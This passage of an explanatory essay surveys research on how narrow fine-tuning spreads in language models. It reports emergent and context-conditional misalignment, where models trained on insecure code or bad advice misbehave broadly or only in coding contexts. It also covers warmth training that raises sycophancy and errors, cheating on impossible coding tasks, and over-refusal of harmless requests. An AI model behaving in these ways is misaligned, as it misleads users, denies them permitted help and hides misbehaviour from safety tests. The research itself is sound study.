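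### How far the misbehaviour spreads

The misbehaviour is stronger on some requests than on others. Li and colleagues collected 822 real chatbot requests that could be answered harmfully. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each request was from the average training example in the model's activations. After the training, another model rated how evil the trained model's answers were from 0 to 100.

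In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models given harmful training gave worse answers to requests closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between a request's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73. For the same models without the harmful training, it was −0.07. They also found that misbehaviour was uneven across questions and could be predicted from activations from before the training.

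The figure of −0.73 makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 requests, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation for the part of the network where it was strongest. The ratings were also imperfect, correlating at about 0.6 with human ratings. Adding a few random characters to a request could change the answer drastically, in ways that distance didn't predict.

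Still, the pattern held for every combination, as an exemplar model would predict. The models extended bad behaviour by similarity, but much more widely than the uniformity of the examples suggested.

The format of the examples affected how far the misbehaviour spread. In one training set, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly replies that it rules out donating for at least six months. Li and colleagues rewrote advice like this as code with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the format cut the models' misbehaviour by 52.5 per cent on average. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so code was probably further from them in the models' similarity spaces.

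Other researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that the model takes on an evil persona. Li and colleagues dispute this. Models they simply instructed to be evil gave worse answers on average than the trained ones, and the answers had no consistent relation to distance. This shows that training a model on narrow examples differs from telling it to play a villain. It doesn't quite rule out a persona, since a model could have learned one that appears more often in situations that resemble its training.

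A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a single concept of evil. The researchers took a model trained on bad medical advice, which misbehaved in 4.5 per cent of its answers. Removing the direction in its activations most associated with its own misbehaviour cut the rate to 1.3 per cent. Removing instead the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. Both models misbehaved broadly, but apparently in different ways, so "behave badly" may be several concepts for a model.

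### Good behaviour spreads too

Narrow lessons in good behaviour can also have broad effects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models trained on the same data, except that 5 per cent of one model's training consisted of conversations about health. In those conversations, the model earned rewards for behaviour such as being truthful and avoiding unnecessary risks. It scored higher than the other model on 17 of 19 tests that the researchers describe as outside health, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. On a test with impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14 to 40 per cent. One test result got significantly worse.

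The rewards seem to have caused this, rather than the choice of conversations. In a separate comparison using conversations from many domains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model with rewards for good behaviour and another on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness. The first improved on seven of ten tests, while the second didn't improve significantly on any.

The health conversations were all on one topic, but they probably taught a variety of traits, since the researchers' full set of conversations covered fifteen, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. If the model compared topics, the examples were uniform, and the broad improvement could contradict the prediction about uniform examples. If it compared the assistant's conduct, the examples were varied, and the improvement could support the prediction about varied ones.

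How far a model extends its examples also depends on what it learned beforehand. Anthropic trained models on different documents, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model extended the preferences to subjects such as art and transport, in line with its documents. Because the examples were identical, their variety can't explain why the models learned different values.

### The side effects of kindness

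A model can pick up unwelcome behavior along with a value. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its facts. The rewriting was not meant to teach the models to make mistakes.

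The warm models made more mistakes anyway. Their error rate on factual and medical questions was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and 11 points when users added a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

To test whether retraining alone caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same responses in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. Narrow subject matter is also unlikely to explain the errors, because the researchers had drawn equally on six kinds of conversation, including factual, creative and technical ones.

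People often soften hard truths to avoid conflict, so warmth and agreement often go together in conversation. A model trained on human writing may therefore represent them as similar. To separate them, it would need examples of warm replies that tell users they are wrong, and its training data may have had too few. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, but say whether this would work is still an open question.

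Training models on other values has side effects too. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 15 values, one value at a time, and also instructed each model to express its value. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for any of the values, even violence, made models more likely to validate users' feelings and opinions.

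Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests, and training for deception or violence made them refuse fewer. But training for creativity, which a developer might have thought unrelated to harm, reduced refusals even more than training for violence did.

The number of examples is a poor guide to how widely a model will apply a value. With 3,590 examples of justice, models expressed it in about 50 per cent of their answers, while with 30,779 examples of creativity they expressed it in about 22 per cent. The test questions were about political issues, where justice comes up naturally, so these figures don't show that justice is easier to learn.

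### Harmless requests that look harmful

Models sometimes refuse requests that only sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The paper reports that when developers strengthen a model's training against harmful requests, the model may also become much more likely to reject harmless ones that resemble them. Researchers test for this with collections such as XSTest, which *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes as 250 safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones.

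Such a refusal is a boundary error, because the model has put a harmless case in the harmful category. Missing contrasts in the training data could explain it. If every training request that contains "kill" is harmful and every harmless one is about something like baking bread, the data fit a rule based on the word as well as one based on the intention. If the harmful examples are also more varied than the harmless ones, a category variability effect could also lead the model to classify borderline requests as harmful.

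Training on good behaviour in many domains made the OpenAI model somewhat more cautious. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Some of these refusals may have been right. On the tests of good behaviour, many of which involve risky requests, refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent. The model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model had refused, so refusing more doesn't fully explain its better results.

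*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that rates of mistaken refusal depend heavily on which requests researchers choose, who or what judges the answers, and how people are using the model. The 2.7 per cent figure therefore cannot be assumed to be typical of AI models.

### What a contrasting example can fix

The obvious remedy is to add the missing contrasts, though how much one contrast helps depends on how the model learns. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and then has to name a green circle, which has the colour of the dax and the shape of the fep.

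Now the learner also sees a purple diamond called a "fep". Someone looking for a rule will conclude that colour matters and shape doesn't, since a diamond can be a "dax" or a "fep", and will call the green circle a "dax". The purple diamond doesn't help an exemplar learner, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested standard neural networks on problems of this kind and found that they relied heavily on similarity to examples. Those networks were much simpler than today's language models, but if a language model learned the same way, seeing an answer to "How to kill a python process" would help it with other questions about stopping programs, and much less with "How do I shoot a good portrait?" Developers would need contrasting examples for each kind of misleading request, much as a learner who stores cases needs an example of every subtype.

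An experiment on emergent misalignment shows how a contrast can move the boundary to the wrong place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes mixing insecure code with ordinary examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table shows how often two models then misbehaved, with and without an instruction that set up a coding context:

| Share of insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no coding context | GPT-4o, coding context | GPT-4.1, no coding context | GPT-4.1, coding context |
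|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the data was good examples, they almost eliminated misbehaviour in general conversation. That fits the idea that counterexamples narrow a model's concept while uniform examples don't. But the good examples came from a different source than the insecure code, so the models could tell the two apart by whether the context involved programming. They seem to have learned to misbehave in coding contexts, and a safety test without code would have missed that misbehaviour.

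Counterexamples help most when they lie close to the boundary, so the models might have learned a narrower lesson if they had also been trained on good behaviour in coding contexts, such as honest answers to a programmer's personal questions.

### What a test of variety would need

There is little direct evidence on whether more varied examples make a model extend a value further. Anthropic calls the diversity of its training data crucial, but the software tools it added, which went unused, varied the setting and not the value. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more varied data helped models that check other models for misbehaviour to detect scheming, but had little effect or even did harm elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on health alone and another on many domains, but reported their results on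 different sets of tests, so the figures don't show which model extended its lessons further.

To test directly how far a model extends honesty, researchers could train two copies of it, each on a different set of 4,000 examples of honesty. One set would contain only feedback on short stories, and the other would be divided among stories, medicine, law and politics. The researchers would then test both copies on new situations, such as an employee asking whether to report a colleague.

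If researchers chose the new situations at random, the varied set would have an unfair advantage, because more of the situations would be close to one of its examples. To avoid this, researchers could measure distance using the model's activations before training, and pick situations equally far from the nearest example in each set. If the copy trained on the varied set were still more honest in those situations, the variety itself would probably be responsible, not just better coverage.

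A third set could cover only short stories, with problems ranging from a clumsy sentence to a plagiarized plot. This would increase the spread without adding new subjects, so comparing it with the other two sets would help show whether spread or the number of subtypes makes a model extend a value further.
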